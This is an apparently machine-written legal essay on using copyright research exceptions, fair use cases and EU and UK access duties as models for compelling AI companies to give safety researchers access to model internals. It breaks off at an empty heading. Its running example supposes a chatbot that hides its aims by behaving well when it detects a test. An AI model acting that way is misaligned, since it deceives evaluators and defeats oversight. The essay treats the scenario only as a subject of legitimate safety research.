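# Copyright research exceptions as a model for compelled access to AI systems for safety research

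## The question and the background it needs

Copyright gives the makers of books, films, music and software the right to stop other people from copying their work. Most legal systems limit that right for the sake of scholarship. A research exception is a rule that lets researchers use a protected work without the owner's permission. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all have such rules for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of large collections of text, images or data to find patterns. These rules exist roughly because owners lose little and the public gains knowledge. AI companies keep the insides of their most capable systems closed to most outsiders. The same reasoning might support compelled access to these systems, meaning access that a company must give because a law, a regulator or a court requires it.

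A university team might want to know whether a widely used chatbot conceals its aims, perhaps by behaving well when it detects a test and differently the rest of the time. The model behind the chatbot is proprietary. One company controls it, runs it on its own servers and sells access to it. The team can type prompts and read replies for as long as the company keeps the team's account open. But a model that hides its aims skilfully could produce the same replies as one with nothing to hide, so the team would like to examine the model's internal workings.

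### Models and levels of access

A language model is stored as a short program and a very large table of numbers, often billions, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well on its training material. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while turning a particular prompt into a reply. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) compare inspecting activations to viewing the specific computations behind an answer.

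*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts researchers' access into three levels. Black-box access covers prompts and outputs, sometimes including the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. This lets researchers ask the same question in many different wordings, or set up a scenario that rewards dishonesty. Grey-box access adds some further information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. If the model replied "no", for example, researchers could see that "yes" was nearly as likely, which they couldn't learn from the reply alone.

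White-box access lets the team read the model's internal activations, compute gradients (measures of how a small change in each weight would change the result) and fine-tune the model (train it further on examples the team chooses). To study concealment, the team might record activations while the model gives true answers and while it gives false ones, look for a pattern that separates the two, and check for that pattern when the model describes its own goals. The team might also change the activations partway through a calculation and see whether the reply changes. The line between white-box and grey-box access is not sharp, since Charnock and colleagues count a limited view of activations as grey-box.

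Bucknall and Trager found that interpretability research, which studies a model's internal computations to explain or predict its behaviour, is among the kinds of work that need the most access, often including the ability to modify internals as well as see them. Much other research needs less. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) noted in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that inputs and outputs may be enough for a researcher who suspects unlawful discrimination, whereas estimating the damage from malign use of an advanced model may require much more.

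Researchers can have white-box access to a model without holding its weights. Under hosted access, they run their tests on a system that the company or a trusted third party controls, and take away only the results. Bucknall and Trager proposed something similar with "research APIs", which would give trusted researchers more access than the public gets. An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another.

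### What the owner can invoke

Three legal interests bear on the team's plans. Copyright restricts the copying of original expression but does not protect ideas, facts or methods. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. It can cover things that are not expression, such as a method or a table of figures. Machine learning models may qualify in some circumstances, according to *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), but an owner who sues over disclosure has to show that it took reasonable precautions. Weights that a company keeps on guarded servers look like a good candidate for trade secret protection.

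The third interest is contract. Anyone who opens an account accepts terms of service. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) surveys these terms, including restrictions on building rival models, scraping, reverse engineering and many harmful uses. Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce many of the terms. They found no model creator that had sought damages or an injunction, but companies had suspended accounts. If a team's only access is an account, suspension ends its project without a lawsuit, which is one reason Henderson and Lemley think such terms chill good-faith research.

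### Whether weights are copyright works

A copyright exception may not reach a company's model weights directly, because the company may not own copyright in them. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are probably unprotectable in most cases under US law, for two reasons. First, copyright requires a human author who controls the expression, but engineers choose the data and methods, and an automated process sets the individual numbers. Second, US law excludes procedures, processes and methods of operation from copyright, and a weight's only role is to make the model work.

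One reply compares weights to ordinary software. Copying a program's object code, the ones and zeros that a machine executes, infringes copyright even though no human can read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code derives from source code that a programmer wrote, whereas weights derive from no such human-written original. The distinction seems sound, but it comes from two scholars, not a court. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear a case about artwork that an AI system had generated autonomously, leaving the human authorship requirement in place (the law firm Morgan Lewis, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works*, 2026). That helps the sceptics only indirectly, because the case was not about weights.

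The law is just as unsettled elsewhere. A post on the Wolters Kluwer copyright blog, *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, finds much the same obstacles in EU law and suggests relying instead on the separate EU database right. That right lasts 15 years and belongs only to EU-based makers who have invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. EU case law does not count money spent on creating the contents, which makes the right harder to claim for model weights, since training creates them. In China, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled in March 2025 that unfair competition law, not copyright, protected the architecture and parameters of a photo-effects model belonging to Douyin (National Law Review, *Beijing Intellectual Property Court*, 2025).

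*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether the trainers count as authors, but argues that if a model's weights are a compressed version of the training set, the copyrights in the training set extend to the weights. Novelists and newspapers whose texts were used in training would then be among the model's copyright holders.

A research exception to copyright would not by itself give the team access to the weights, whether or not weights are copyright works. If they are not, there is no exclusive right for an exception to limit, and research exceptions can serve only as a model for some new rule. If they are, an exception may excuse copying the weights, but the team would still need access to the file on the company's servers.

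### Five things the law can give a researcher

"Access" can mean quite different legal entitlements, and conflating them leads to errors in the argument for compelled access. Copyright law has an example of each.

The most familiar kind of research permission is permission to copy. A historian whose library subscribes to a newspaper archive may want to download thousands of articles and count how often a phrase appears. Section 29A of the UK's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* allows a person with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis, provided the sole purpose is non-commercial research. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) contains a similar exception for research organisations and cultural heritage institutions. Both exceptions require lawful access, meaning that the researcher must already have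 a legal way to reach the work. Szkalej (2025) argues in *The Paradox of Lawful Text and Data Mining?* that this condition can make the EU exception unusable.

The exception also limits what contracts can forbid. The archive's subscription terms might prohibit the historian from doing automated analysis that copyright law permits. Section 29A makes such a term unenforceable to the extent that it blocks the permitted copying. The EU directive has an equivalent rule for its research exception.

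A researcher may also need permission to bypass a digital lock, a technical measure that controls access to a work or copying of it. Film scholars who want to analyse a thousand DVDs have to break the encryption on each one. Section 1201 of the US copyright statute forbids this but lets the Librarian of Congress grant exemptions every three years (US Copyright Office, *Chapter 12*). One current exemption lets university researchers break the locks on films for text and data mining if the institution lawfully owns the copies or holds a licence without a time limit (US Copyright Office, *Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention*). A parallel exemption for e-books excludes computer programs. In 2024 the office turned down an exemption for AI security research (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). The EU directive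 overrides contracts but gives users no right to remove locks themselves, as the campaign group COMMUNIA points out in *TL;DR Article 7 Contractual and Technological Override*.

EU law instead requires copyright owners to provide the means of using an exception. Under Article 6(4) of the European Union's *Directive 2001/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), member states must step in when owners have not done so voluntarily. The UK follows this pattern with a complaints procedure. A researcher who has bought a copy-protected work and failed to reach agreement with the copyright owner can complain to the government. Officials look for a voluntary solution, and if they find none, a minister decides. The government's *Guidance on the technological protection measures (TPMs) complaints process*, updated in July 2026, excludes computer programs from the scheme and requires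 the complainant to have lawful access already.

The last entitlement is a duty on the owner to hand over a copy or open a system. Publishers have long had such a duty. Under the UK's *Legal Deposit Libraries Act 2003*, anyone who publishes a book must deliver a copy to a deposit library at their own expense. AI law has a narrower counterpart in *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access through APIs or other technical means, including source code. A draft of its procedural rules also listed model weights and internal access, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. Access goes only to the Commission and the experts it appoints, so the article does not directly help university teams pursue their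 own research questions.

Research exceptions mostly consist of permission to copy, protection against restrictive contract terms and, in some places, permission to bypass digital locks. Each removes a legal obstacle for someone who can already reach the work. Our university team can already reach a prompt box. Permission to copy would let it keep and analyse the replies, and protection against contract terms would stop the company from suing over a test that its terms forbid. A right to bypass locks would do little, because the weights are on someone else's computer. The US exemption for security research covers a device the researcher has lawfully acquired, or a system whose owner or operator has agreed to the research, and it gives no immunity under computer-crime law.

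So compelled access requires placing one of the two duties on the owner. The duty to provide the means of using an exception is closer to existing copyright law, but it presupposes lawful access. A chatbot subscription gives lawful access to answers, and it is hard to argue that this extends to the weights. For white-box research, the team would probably need the owner to have a duty to open the system, either by delivering a copy or by providing hosted access.

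### The argument in steps

The case for such a law can be set out as four premises and a conclusion.

1. Safety research on AI systems serves the public.
2. Some of that research needs deeper access than prompts and replies.
3. The companies that own the systems will not grant enough of that access voluntarily.
4. Safeguards can keep the harm to those companies within reasonable bounds.
5. Therefore the law may require the companies to give access.

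Different people have defended different parts of this argument. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access makes evaluations more reliable, that outside evaluators often do not get it, and that companies can manage most of the security risk. Their paper is about good evaluation practice, not copyright. In comments that NTIA collected, a Stanford research centre came close to the conclusion when it recommended mandated researcher access "mediated by provider consent". It is odd to call access mandated if the provider must consent to it, and the wording shows how easily people in this debate shift between asking for access and requiring it.

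Each premise needs a different kind of evidence. The claim that safety research serves the public is a value judgement, and the best guides to how law treats such judgements are the legal texts and the US rulemaking record, where officials had to weigh research against owners' interests. Whether deeper access reveals more is an empirical question, and controlled experiments that give testers different levels of access to the same model can answer much of it. Evidence on whether companies will grant access voluntarily comes from surveys of researchers, the terms of existing access schemes, and natural experiments, in which an outside event changed access for one group of researchers but not another.

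The premise about harm draws on trade secret law, constitutional protections for property and speech, and the record of leaks and misuse. Copyright's answer may not transfer to AI systems. The European Union's legislators reasoned in the preamble to the 2019 directive that an exception limited to scientific research would do owners only minimal harm, so they told member states not to provide compensation. They had in mind copies of articles and databases that researchers could already read. Leaked model weights could cost a company far more than a leaked journal article costs a publisher, and could give anyone a dangerous capability.

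Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion goes a step further, because research exceptions limit an owner's power to stop other people from doing something, while compelled access makes the owner act. A reason strong enough to justify an exception may be too weak to justify compelled access. How strong the reason for compelled access must be depends partly on the conditions researchers must already meet before copyright law lets them copy.

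## What copyright's research tests require

A country that wants to let researchers copy protected works must stay within treaty limits and decide who may copy, what they may copy and why. The negotiators of the first copyright treaty took it for granted that authors' rights would have limits, but agreeing on how generous the exceptions could be took much longer. A study of exceptions by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, quotes Numa Droz, a Swiss delegate, who observed in 1884 that "limits to absolute protection are rightly set by the public interest".

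### The three-step test

Article 9(2) of the *Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works*, added in Stockholm in 1967, lets countries permit copying under three conditions: the exception must be limited to certain special cases, the copying must not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, and it must not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. Article 13 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, extends almost the same test to every exclusive right in copyright, such as the right to perform a work in public. An exception that fails any one of the three conditions breaches TRIPS.

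The best-known interpretation of these words comes from a WTO dispute over music in bars and shops. Section 110(5) of the US copyright statute let many businesses play radio and television broadcasts to their customers without paying songwriters. The European Communities complained, and in 2000 a WTO panel ruled on two exemptions in that section. The panel accepted the homestyle exemption, which covered small shops and cafés using an ordinary household radio or television, and which by then applied only to works such as operas and musicals. It rejected the much broader business exemption, which covered other music and applied to any restaurant or bar under 3,750 square feet and any shop under 2,000, whatever equipment they used.

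An exception counts as a special case only if it is clearly defined and narrow in reach. The business exemption was clearly defined because it depended on floor area, but it covered roughly 73 per cent of American bars, 70 per cent of restaurants and 45 per cent of shops. The panel counted every business that could use the exemption, despite the American argument that many would never play the radio.

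The panel rejected the European side's further argument that an exception needs a legitimate public policy purpose. In its view, an exception can be a special case even if nobody can discern a legitimate purpose, and lawmakers' stated aims matter only as evidence of the exception's scope. Advocates of AI safety research therefore could not rely on the importance of preventing disasters to show that a law opening AI models to researchers meets this step of the test. The law would have a better chance if it named a small class of researchers and a definite kind of research.

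The panel held that an exception conflicts with normal exploitation when the exempted uses compete with the ways owners normally make money from a right and deprive them of significant or tangible gains. The United States replied that songwriters had never made much money from restaurants, estimating that between 10.5 and 19 per cent of restaurants had held licences. The panel thought this proved little, because if existing payments defined what was normal, a country could deny a right and then cite the lack of payments as evidence that the denial did no harm. It therefore also counted uses that could plausibly become valuable. It judged each exclusive right separately, so songwriters' larger income from broadcasters did not excuse free use in bars.

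AI companies might come to sell deep access to outside auditors, as they already sell the ability to prompt their models. On the panel's reasoning, a free statutory right to the same access could cut off a plausible source of income, even if few people were buying it yet. The company's subscription revenue would not overcome that objection. But the panel also refused to treat every commercially useful act as part of normal exploitation, because hardly any exception could survive if it did. A university study of whether a model conceals its aims does not compete with the sale of chatbot subscriptions.

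Every exception harms owners to some degree, so the last step is to decide whether the harm is unreasonable. The panel held that it is when an exception causes or could cause "an unreasonable loss of income to the copyright owner", which is close to circular. The panel also reproduced a more helpful example, about photocopying, from the 1967 conference. Making a very large number of copies may conflict with normal exploitation, in which case the law may not allow it at all. A rather large number for use in industry may be acceptable if the users pay fairly. A small number may need no payment, "particularly for individual or scientific use". Payment can therefore make up for some of the harm from more extensive copying. A law on access to AI models could also require payment, for instance by making researchers or the state cover a company's costs.

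Some scholars think courts and panels have read the test too strictly. *A Balanced Interpretation of the "Three-Step Test" in Copyright Law* (Geiger, Hilty, Griffiths and colleagues, 2008), a declaration with signatories from about a dozen countries, calls on judges to weigh the three steps together instead of requiring an exception to pass each one separately. Under the declaration, an exception does not conflict with normal exploitation if it rests on important competing considerations. The declaration also calls on judges to respect the interests of third parties, including the public interest in scientific progress.

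The TRIPS articles on patents, industrial designs and trade marks mention the legitimate interests of third parties, and Article 13 does not. Geiger and colleagues call this an omission that judges must address, and it is their main evidence from the treaty text. But it also supports the opposite reading, because negotiators who wrote the phrase into three other articles of the same agreement plainly knew how to include it, and the WTO panel had noted the contrast with the patent article. The declaration therefore looks doubtful as a reading of Article 13. It is more useful to a legislator drafting a new rule for AI models. Article 13 governs exceptions to copyright, so if model weights are not copyright works, nothing in it would stop the legislator from counting scientific progress as a reason in its own right.

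### Fair use and the study of software

American judges already consider public benefit when they decide fair use cases. Section 107 of the US copyright statute requires them to consider the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the copyrighted work; how much of it the user took; and the effect of the use on the work's potential market or value. Judges may also consider other factors, and they weigh all of them case by case.

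The case closest to interpretability research involved Accolade, a company that wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console around 1990. It had considered taking a licence, but Sega would have insisted on manufacturing all of Accolade's games. Accolade bought a console and three Sega game cartridges, used a decompiler to translate their object code into readable form, and compared the three programs to find what they had in common. Its engineers then altered the code, ran it again and studied the results. They wrote a manual describing what the console required, and Accolade used it to write the parts of its own games that interact with the console. According to Accolade's employees, the only Sega code in those games was a header of 20 to 25 bytes, in programs of at least 500,000 bytes.

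Sega sued, and a trial judge ordered Accolade to stop, but the appeals court reversed. Judge Reinhardt (1992), in *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc*, accepted that Accolade had copied whole programs and that copying for study can infringe even if the final product contains nothing copied. He excused the copying because copyright does not protect the way a program functions, and in this case the functions were hidden in code that people could not read. If nobody could lawfully copy the code to read it, Sega would have had a monopoly over ideas that Congress had left free for everyone.

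Reinhardt gave little weight to Accolade being a business and a direct rival, because its immediate purpose was to study how the console worked and the public gained a wider choice of games. As for the market, Accolade had not copied anything that players enjoyed in Sega's games, and a customer could easily buy both companies' products. The amount Accolade copied counted only slightly against it because its final use of the material was so limited.

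The ruling requires that disassembly be the only way to reach the unprotected elements, and that the person doing it have a legitimate reason. Reinhardt applied the first condition by considering the alternatives. Peeling open the chips would have produced only a diagram of the same unreadable code. Having programmers work in a "clean room", where they see specifications but never the original code, would have required specifications that Accolade could get only by disassembly. He also refused to recognise a general right to disassemble programs, because the ideas behind some of them, such as word processors, are visible on the screen and can be learned without copying the code.

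Interpretability researchers do something similar when they read a model's activations, change them and see how the reply changes. Applied to AI, Reinhardt's first condition, that there be no other way to get the information, would exclude a team that could answer its question by typing prompts. A team looking for concealed aims would have a better case if it could show that prompts are not enough. The ruling would still apply only by analogy, because Accolade already had the cartridges and the researchers would be asking for access to a model they don't have.

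Eight years later the same court made the condition easier to meet. Connectix had written a program that let people play PlayStation games on a Macintosh. To build it, engineers copied the BIOS, the software that controls the console's basic operations, and ran it on computers that simulated the rest of the console so that they could watch the signals between the two. Sony objected that Connectix could have disassembled the BIOS once and made far fewer copies. Judge Canby (2000), in *Sony Computer Entertainment v. Connectix Corporation*, replied that the method has to be necessary but the number of times engineers apply it does not matter, because counting copies would push engineers towards the least efficient way of working. Canby also declined to separate "studying" a program from "using" it, because reverse engineering involves repeated trial and error.

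Both points would help safety researchers, who rarely know in advance which tests will matter and would find it hard to work under a rule that rationed each query or inspection of the activations.

Canby accepted that Sony might lose console sales but still found the copying fair, because Connectix had written a new product and was a legitimate competitor. The Supreme Court had reasoned similarly about criticism in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), saying that copyright law does not recognise the harm when a scathing parody destroys demand for the original. By the same logic, if a company loses customers because researchers found a dangerous flaw in its model, that loss does not count against fair use.

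Neither court required the copyright owner to help. Sony had refused Connectix's request for technical assistance, and the ruling did not change that. Fair use also does not necessarily excuse breaking a digital lock, so a researcher may need an exemption under section 1201.

*Google v. Oracle* (2021) is less about research, but it settles that public benefit counts in judging whether copying is fair. Google had copied about 11,500 lines of code from Java, Oracle's programming platform, so that programmers who knew Java could write for Android phones. These "declaring" lines, which programmers use to call up ready-made functions, made up 0.4 per cent of the relevant code. The Supreme Court found the copying fair by six votes to two. The majority reasoned that Google had taken only what it needed to let programmers apply their existing skills, and it weighed the likely public benefits of the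 copying alongside Oracle's possible losses. Unlike Accolade, Google kept the copied code in its product, so researchers who copy only to study have an easier case in that respect.

### Mining books and training models

Unlike researchers who study how a program works, researchers who mine books look for patterns across many texts. HathiTrust, a partnership of research libraries, held digital copies of more than ten million works when authors' groups sued it. Anyone could search the full text of the collection. Unless the copyright holder allowed more, the results showed none of a book's text, only the page numbers where the search term appeared and how many times it appeared on each page, according to the Second Circuit's opinion in *Authors Guild, Inc. v. Hathitrust* (2014).

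The court found this an easy case. *Google Books Round 86* (2014), on the law blog The Laboratorium, explains the court's reasoning about the purpose of the use by saying that authors write to be read, not to be searched. HathiTrust kept four complete copies, two on servers and two on backup tapes. According to the US Copyright Office's summary, the court thought the copies were reasonably necessary to run the service and to guard against disaster or data loss, and saw no harm to any existing or potential traditional market for the books. The authors had argued that they could have sold licences for searching, but the court held that lost licence fees count only when the new use substitutes for the original, which a list of page numbers does not.

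This is more favorable to research than the WTO panel's reading of normal exploitation, because under fair use a copyright owner cannot block a new kind of research simply by offering to sell permission for it.

Google's book search went a little further by displaying text. Google divided each page into eighths and showed up to three of these snippets per search. To prevent anyone from piecing together a whole book, it permanently withheld one snippet on every page and one page in ten. The same appeals court upheld the scanning, the search function and the snippets, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc* (2015). In both book cases, the authors warned that hackers might steal the digital copies. The judges considered this a legitimate objection but rejected it because the evidence showed that the libraries and Google had protected their systems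 well.

The arrangement resembles hosted access to an AI model. The user sends a question, a computer processes the full text, and the user gets a limited answer but no copy of the text. The courts were confident in the arrangement largely because of those limits. But the host was a library or a search company that had its own copies, so the authors did not have to do anything. The owner of a proprietary model is usually the only possible host.

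The first American rulings on AI training, all from 2025, did not involve academic research and affect researchers only indirectly. As trial-court decisions, they bind no other court. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a start-up had used a publisher's summaries of legal points to train a competing legal search tool. Judge Bibas rejected its fair use defence. He distinguished the *Sega* and *Connectix* rulings because the defendants in those cases had to copy code to reach the ideas inside it, and Ross did not. That makes it more important for anyone relying on those rulings to show that copying was necessary.

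In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had offered little evidence of harm, but he warned that large numbers of AI-written books could dilute the market for books written by people. That theory poses little risk to a team that publishes measurements of a model's behaviour.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup held that training a model on books was fair use, as was scanning books that Anthropic had bought. He did not extend this to more than seven million pirated copies that the company had downloaded to build a permanent library, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Courts had not always cared so much about where a copy came from. In the PlayStation case, one engineer had downloaded Sony's BIOS from the internet, but Judge Canby did not think this justified blocking the product, because the download had played a minimal role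 in its development. After *Bartz*, a university team that based its work on leaked model weights would be taking a serious legal risk, even if the same analysis would have been fair use with weights supplied by the company.

### Exceptions written for research

Researchers who rely on fair use can't be sure how a judge will rule. The EU's research exception, Article 3 of the 2019 copyright directive, instead sets fixed rules, including limits on who may use it. The term "research organisations" covers universities, research institutes and other bodies whose main goal is research, provided they are non-profit, reinvest all their profits in research, or pursue a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. A body does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results.

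The tests would probably admit a non-profit AI evaluator and exclude a commercial auditing firm. The rule about decisive influence would also exclude a laboratory controlled by an AI company if the company saw its findings first. But the research can benefit companies as well as academia, at least in the view of German courts. In 2024 a Hamburg court applied the German version of Article 3 to LAION, a non-profit that had compiled a free dataset for training image models, even though companies also used the dataset. An appeals court upheld the outcome in 2025.

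Article 3 also divides responsibility for security. Researchers must store their copies with an appropriate level of security, and may keep them for further research, including checking results. Owners may protect the security and integrity of the networks and databases that hold the works, but only as far as necessary. A publisher can therefore slow down a program that is overloading its servers, but cannot use security as a pretext for shutting researchers out. This is the closest copyright law comes to a rule for hosted access to an AI model.

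Article 4 allows mining by anyone, for any purpose, including commercial ones. But owners can opt out, and Article 7, which overrides contract terms that conflict with some of the directive's other exceptions, does not apply to Article 4. Article 4 covers computer programs but Article 3 does not, so a university that wants to mine software must rely on an exception that the software's owner can opt out of. If a court classed model weights as a computer program, Article 3, the EU's stronger research exception, would not apply to them.

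An older EU law, the Software Directive, gives people who use programs some rights that no contract can remove. Under Article 5(3), anyone with the right to use a copy of a program may observe, study or test how it functions to work out the ideas behind it, provided they do so during acts they are already entitled to perform, such as loading and running it. The EU's Court of Justice held in *SAS Institute v World Programming* (2012) that an owner could not use licence terms to stop a licensee from studying a program in this way. The right would suit safety researchers well, but it applies only to people entitled to use a copy of the program, and a chatbot account probably does not provide a copy.

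Article 6 allows decompilation, but on stricter terms. Users must need the information to make another program work with the original, must not already have had ready access to it, and may decompile only the necessary parts. They may not use what they learn for other purposes or to write a substantially similar program. Safety research is not a permitted purpose. European law thus permits fewer purposes than the Sega ruling, under which any legitimate reason could suffice.

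Section 29A of the UK's copyright statute restricts the purpose of the analysis but not who does it, so an unaffiliated researcher can rely on it. The researcher must acknowledge the source where practicable, and may not use the copy for anything else or pass it to another person without the owner's permission. The ban on passing copies along protects owners against leaks, but it also requires a second team checking the result to have its own lawful access to the material.

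Japan sets few conditions. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has let people use a work in any way, to the extent necessary, unless their purpose is to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses or to let others enjoy them. The article lists data analysis as an example of a permitted use. It applies equally to universities and companies and does not require lawful access. Its main safeguard, which resembles the treaty test, is that the exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests.

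### Six conditions

None of these laws contains all six conditions below, and countries disagree about some of them. A research exception that combined all six would be a cautious one, the kind owners would find hardest to oppose.

1. A defined public purpose. The WTO panel supplies only half of this, since it required a clear definition and declined to judge whether the purpose was a good one. The other half comes from the EU and UK exceptions, which single out research, and from fair use, under which Reinhardt counted the public benefit of more games.

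2. A qualified user. This comes from the EU's definition of a research organisation. It is the least widely shared condition. The UK restricts the purpose instead, Japan admits everyone, and the winners of the two American console cases were commercial rivals.

3. No more taken than needed. Accolade had to show that there was no other way to learn how the console worked. The EU's decompilation right and Japan's exception also depend on necessity. Canby adds that researchers, having shown that they need a method, may use it as often as the work demands.

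4. No substitute for the owner's product. The treaty rule on normal exploitation, the market factor in fair use and the EU ban on using decompiled information to write a similar program all point this way. A researcher could publish what a model does, but could not use the access to build a competing copy.

5. Safeguards that keep harm reasonable. The standard itself is the last step of the treaty test. The practical measures come from elsewhere: secure storage and network protection in the EU directive, the UK's ban on passing copies along, and the limits on output that reassured the judges in the book-search cases.

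6. Lawful access at the start. EU and UK law require this expressly. Under fair use it is more a matter of degree, although *Bartz* has made a pirated starting copy much harder to defend. For a proprietary model's internals, it is also the one condition that outside researchers cannot meet by designing their study carefully.

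## Whether a permission can become a duty

Outside researchers cannot give themselves lawful access to a proprietary model, so legislators who want them to have it would need to require the company to provide it. A permission to copy does not include such a duty. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld illustrated the difference in 1913 with the owners of a shrimp salad, who tell a guest to eat it if he can but don't promise not to interfere. The guest is free to eat the salad, but the owners can stop him by holding on to the bowl without violating any right of his.

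### Fair use gives no right of access

The best-known ruling against a right of access is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley published *2600*, a magazine for hackers, and its website posted a program that decrypts films on DVD. Film studios sued under section 1201 and won an order against him. On appeal, he argued that a ban on such programs would eliminate fair use of the films. The Second Circuit called this claim extravagant and said fair use had never guaranteed copying by the user's preferred technique or in the format of the original. A critic could still quote the dialogue or use a camcorder to record the film from a monitor.

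An AI company could likewise tell our university team that it already has a prompt box, and that asking for activations is asking for a better format. But a camcorder still records the film, at lower quality, whereas a prompt box doesn't show the activations at all. If some questions about a model can't be answered from its replies, the remark about preferred techniques does not quite fit.

A later case, *Green v. Department of Justice*, leaves less room for finding a duty to provide access. Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, had found security flaws in car anti-theft systems and in Apple's iMessage. He and an inventor argued that section 1201 violated the constitutional protection of free speech, and Green said that fear of liability had kept him from examining some devices. The D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington, rejected the challenge.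 It repeated the Corley court's statement about fair use and denied that the Constitution gives fair users privileged access to works they want to use. It also cited two scholars who had concluded that copyright owners have no affirmative duty to make works available for fair use. The judges thought Green's logic would let a theatre critic who wanted a photograph for a review ignore the theatre's ban on photography.

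These rulings defeat the argument that fair use already includes a right of access. They matter much less for new legislation, because Corley and Green asked judges to override an act of Congress. The Corley court said the policy choice between preventing decryption and protecting communication belonged to Congress. A legislature that wanted to give researchers access to AI models would be making that kind of choice.

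### The researcher who still has to ask

European law looks more promising. Since 2019 the EU's Court of Justice has described copyright exceptions as rights of users, having earlier treated them as departures from the owner's right that judges should read strictly. A right for researchers seems to imply that somebody has a duty to respect it, but Szkalej shows that such a duty achieves little when the right begins only after lawful access.

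A researcher usually needs a subscription to mine a publisher's database, so using the exception still requires the owner's permission, which the exception was meant to make unnecessary. Under EU law, a contract term that forbids mining is unenforceable, but the publisher still decides what the subscription includes. It can leave mining out of the contract and sell a form of access that makes mining hard, such as reading articles in a browser without downloading them. It can also limit access by country. If a Swedish university's licence covers use only in Sweden, its Dutch project partners must travel there or buy their own subscription, which may offer different material.

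Technical measures can have the same effect. A publisher can split documents across many pages, cap the number of requests, or make users solve puzzles to prove they are human. None of these forbids mining, and the publisher can defend many of them as protecting its network, which the EU research exception allows. Szkalej points out that European copyright law does not require owners to design their services so that people can use the exceptions.

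An unenforceable contract term can still restrict researchers, because the publisher faces no penalty for including it and a cautious university will obey it. One research organisation told the European Commission's consultants that its staff avoided tools for mining large collections because a publisher's standard agreement did not allow them.

AI companies have more control over access than these publishers do. Someone who reads articles in a browser sees the whole text, a page at a time, while a chatbot subscriber never sees the model's weights or activations. An exception copied from the EU's text and data mining rule would let researchers analyse whatever the company chose to sell, so the company could comply in full while selling only the chatbot's replies.

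### A duty to supply the means

Article 6(4) of the European Union's 2001 copyright directive goes further than a permission. For certain exceptions, including the one for teaching and scientific research, member states must make owners provide the means of using the exception if they have not done so voluntarily. Owners must provide only what is necessary to use the exception, and only to users who already have legal access to the work.

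The article originally excluded works that people access on demand under agreed contract terms, including those in most subscription databases. The newer copyright directive (European Union, 2019) extended the duty to on-demand services for its own exceptions, including the one for research mining.

Szkalej doubts that researchers will gain much from the change. A cap on requests may not legally count as a digital lock, and a researcher who has broken the terms of a subscription may no longer have legal access. Because the duty extends only as far as necessary, a publisher could also argue that researchers could print and scan every article instead. That would be extremely expensive, but the provision was designed only to make it possible to use the exceptions, not to make it convenient.

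Member states have put the duty into practice in different ways. Butlen describes how France set up a regulatory authority to balance locks against exceptions and added a requirement about interoperability, the ability of different products to work together. *Fine-tuning EU copyright law to strike a balance between owners and users* (2008) compared national laws and found defects carried over from the directive.

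The United Kingdom's complaints procedure gives researchers something closer to a claim against the owner. Under section 296ZE of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, an individual or a representative of a group may complain. If no voluntary arrangement exists, the minister can order the owner to supply the means of using the exception. The owner then owes the complainant a duty, which no one owed Hohfeld's guest, and the complainant can sue if the owner ignores the order.

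Under the current *Guidance on the technological protection measures (TPMs) complaints process*, officials acknowledge a complaint within ten working days. If talks with the owner fail, they publish the complaint and give both sides 30 working days to comment before the minister decides. The minister may consider whether a version of the work is already on the market on reasonable terms, whether an order would put a large and disproportionate burden on business, and what the user could reasonably have expected when buying the work.

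Officials received ten complaints under the British scheme between October 2003 and April 2020, and none qualified for consideration, according to *Notices of complaint to the Secretary of State under s296ZE CDPA 1988* (2020), a freedom of information release from the UK's Intellectual Property Office. None therefore led to an order. Nine of the complaints concerned computer programs, and the tenth concerned works supplied online under contract, which the scheme still mostly excludes.

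An empty record could mean that owners settle quietly because they know a complaint is possible. There is a little evidence for this, since in 2015 an owner reached an agreement with someone who had complained under a related provision that is no longer in force. But the ten rejected complaints suggest a simpler explanation: people wanted help with software and online services, and Parliament had excluded both. A complaint about a proprietary AI model would probably fail for the same reasons.

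Extending Article 6(4) to software would not be enough to give researchers access to a model. Article 9 of the 2001 directive leaves other laws on trade secrets, security, confidentiality and contract unchanged, so Article 6(4) gives no authority to override a trade secret. Article 6(4) is more useful to AI legislators for its procedure than for its scope. Under a similar procedure for AI, the company would first get a chance to arrange access in its own way, a public authority would step in if it did not, and a researcher could go to court if the company disobeyed the authority.

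### Delivering a copy

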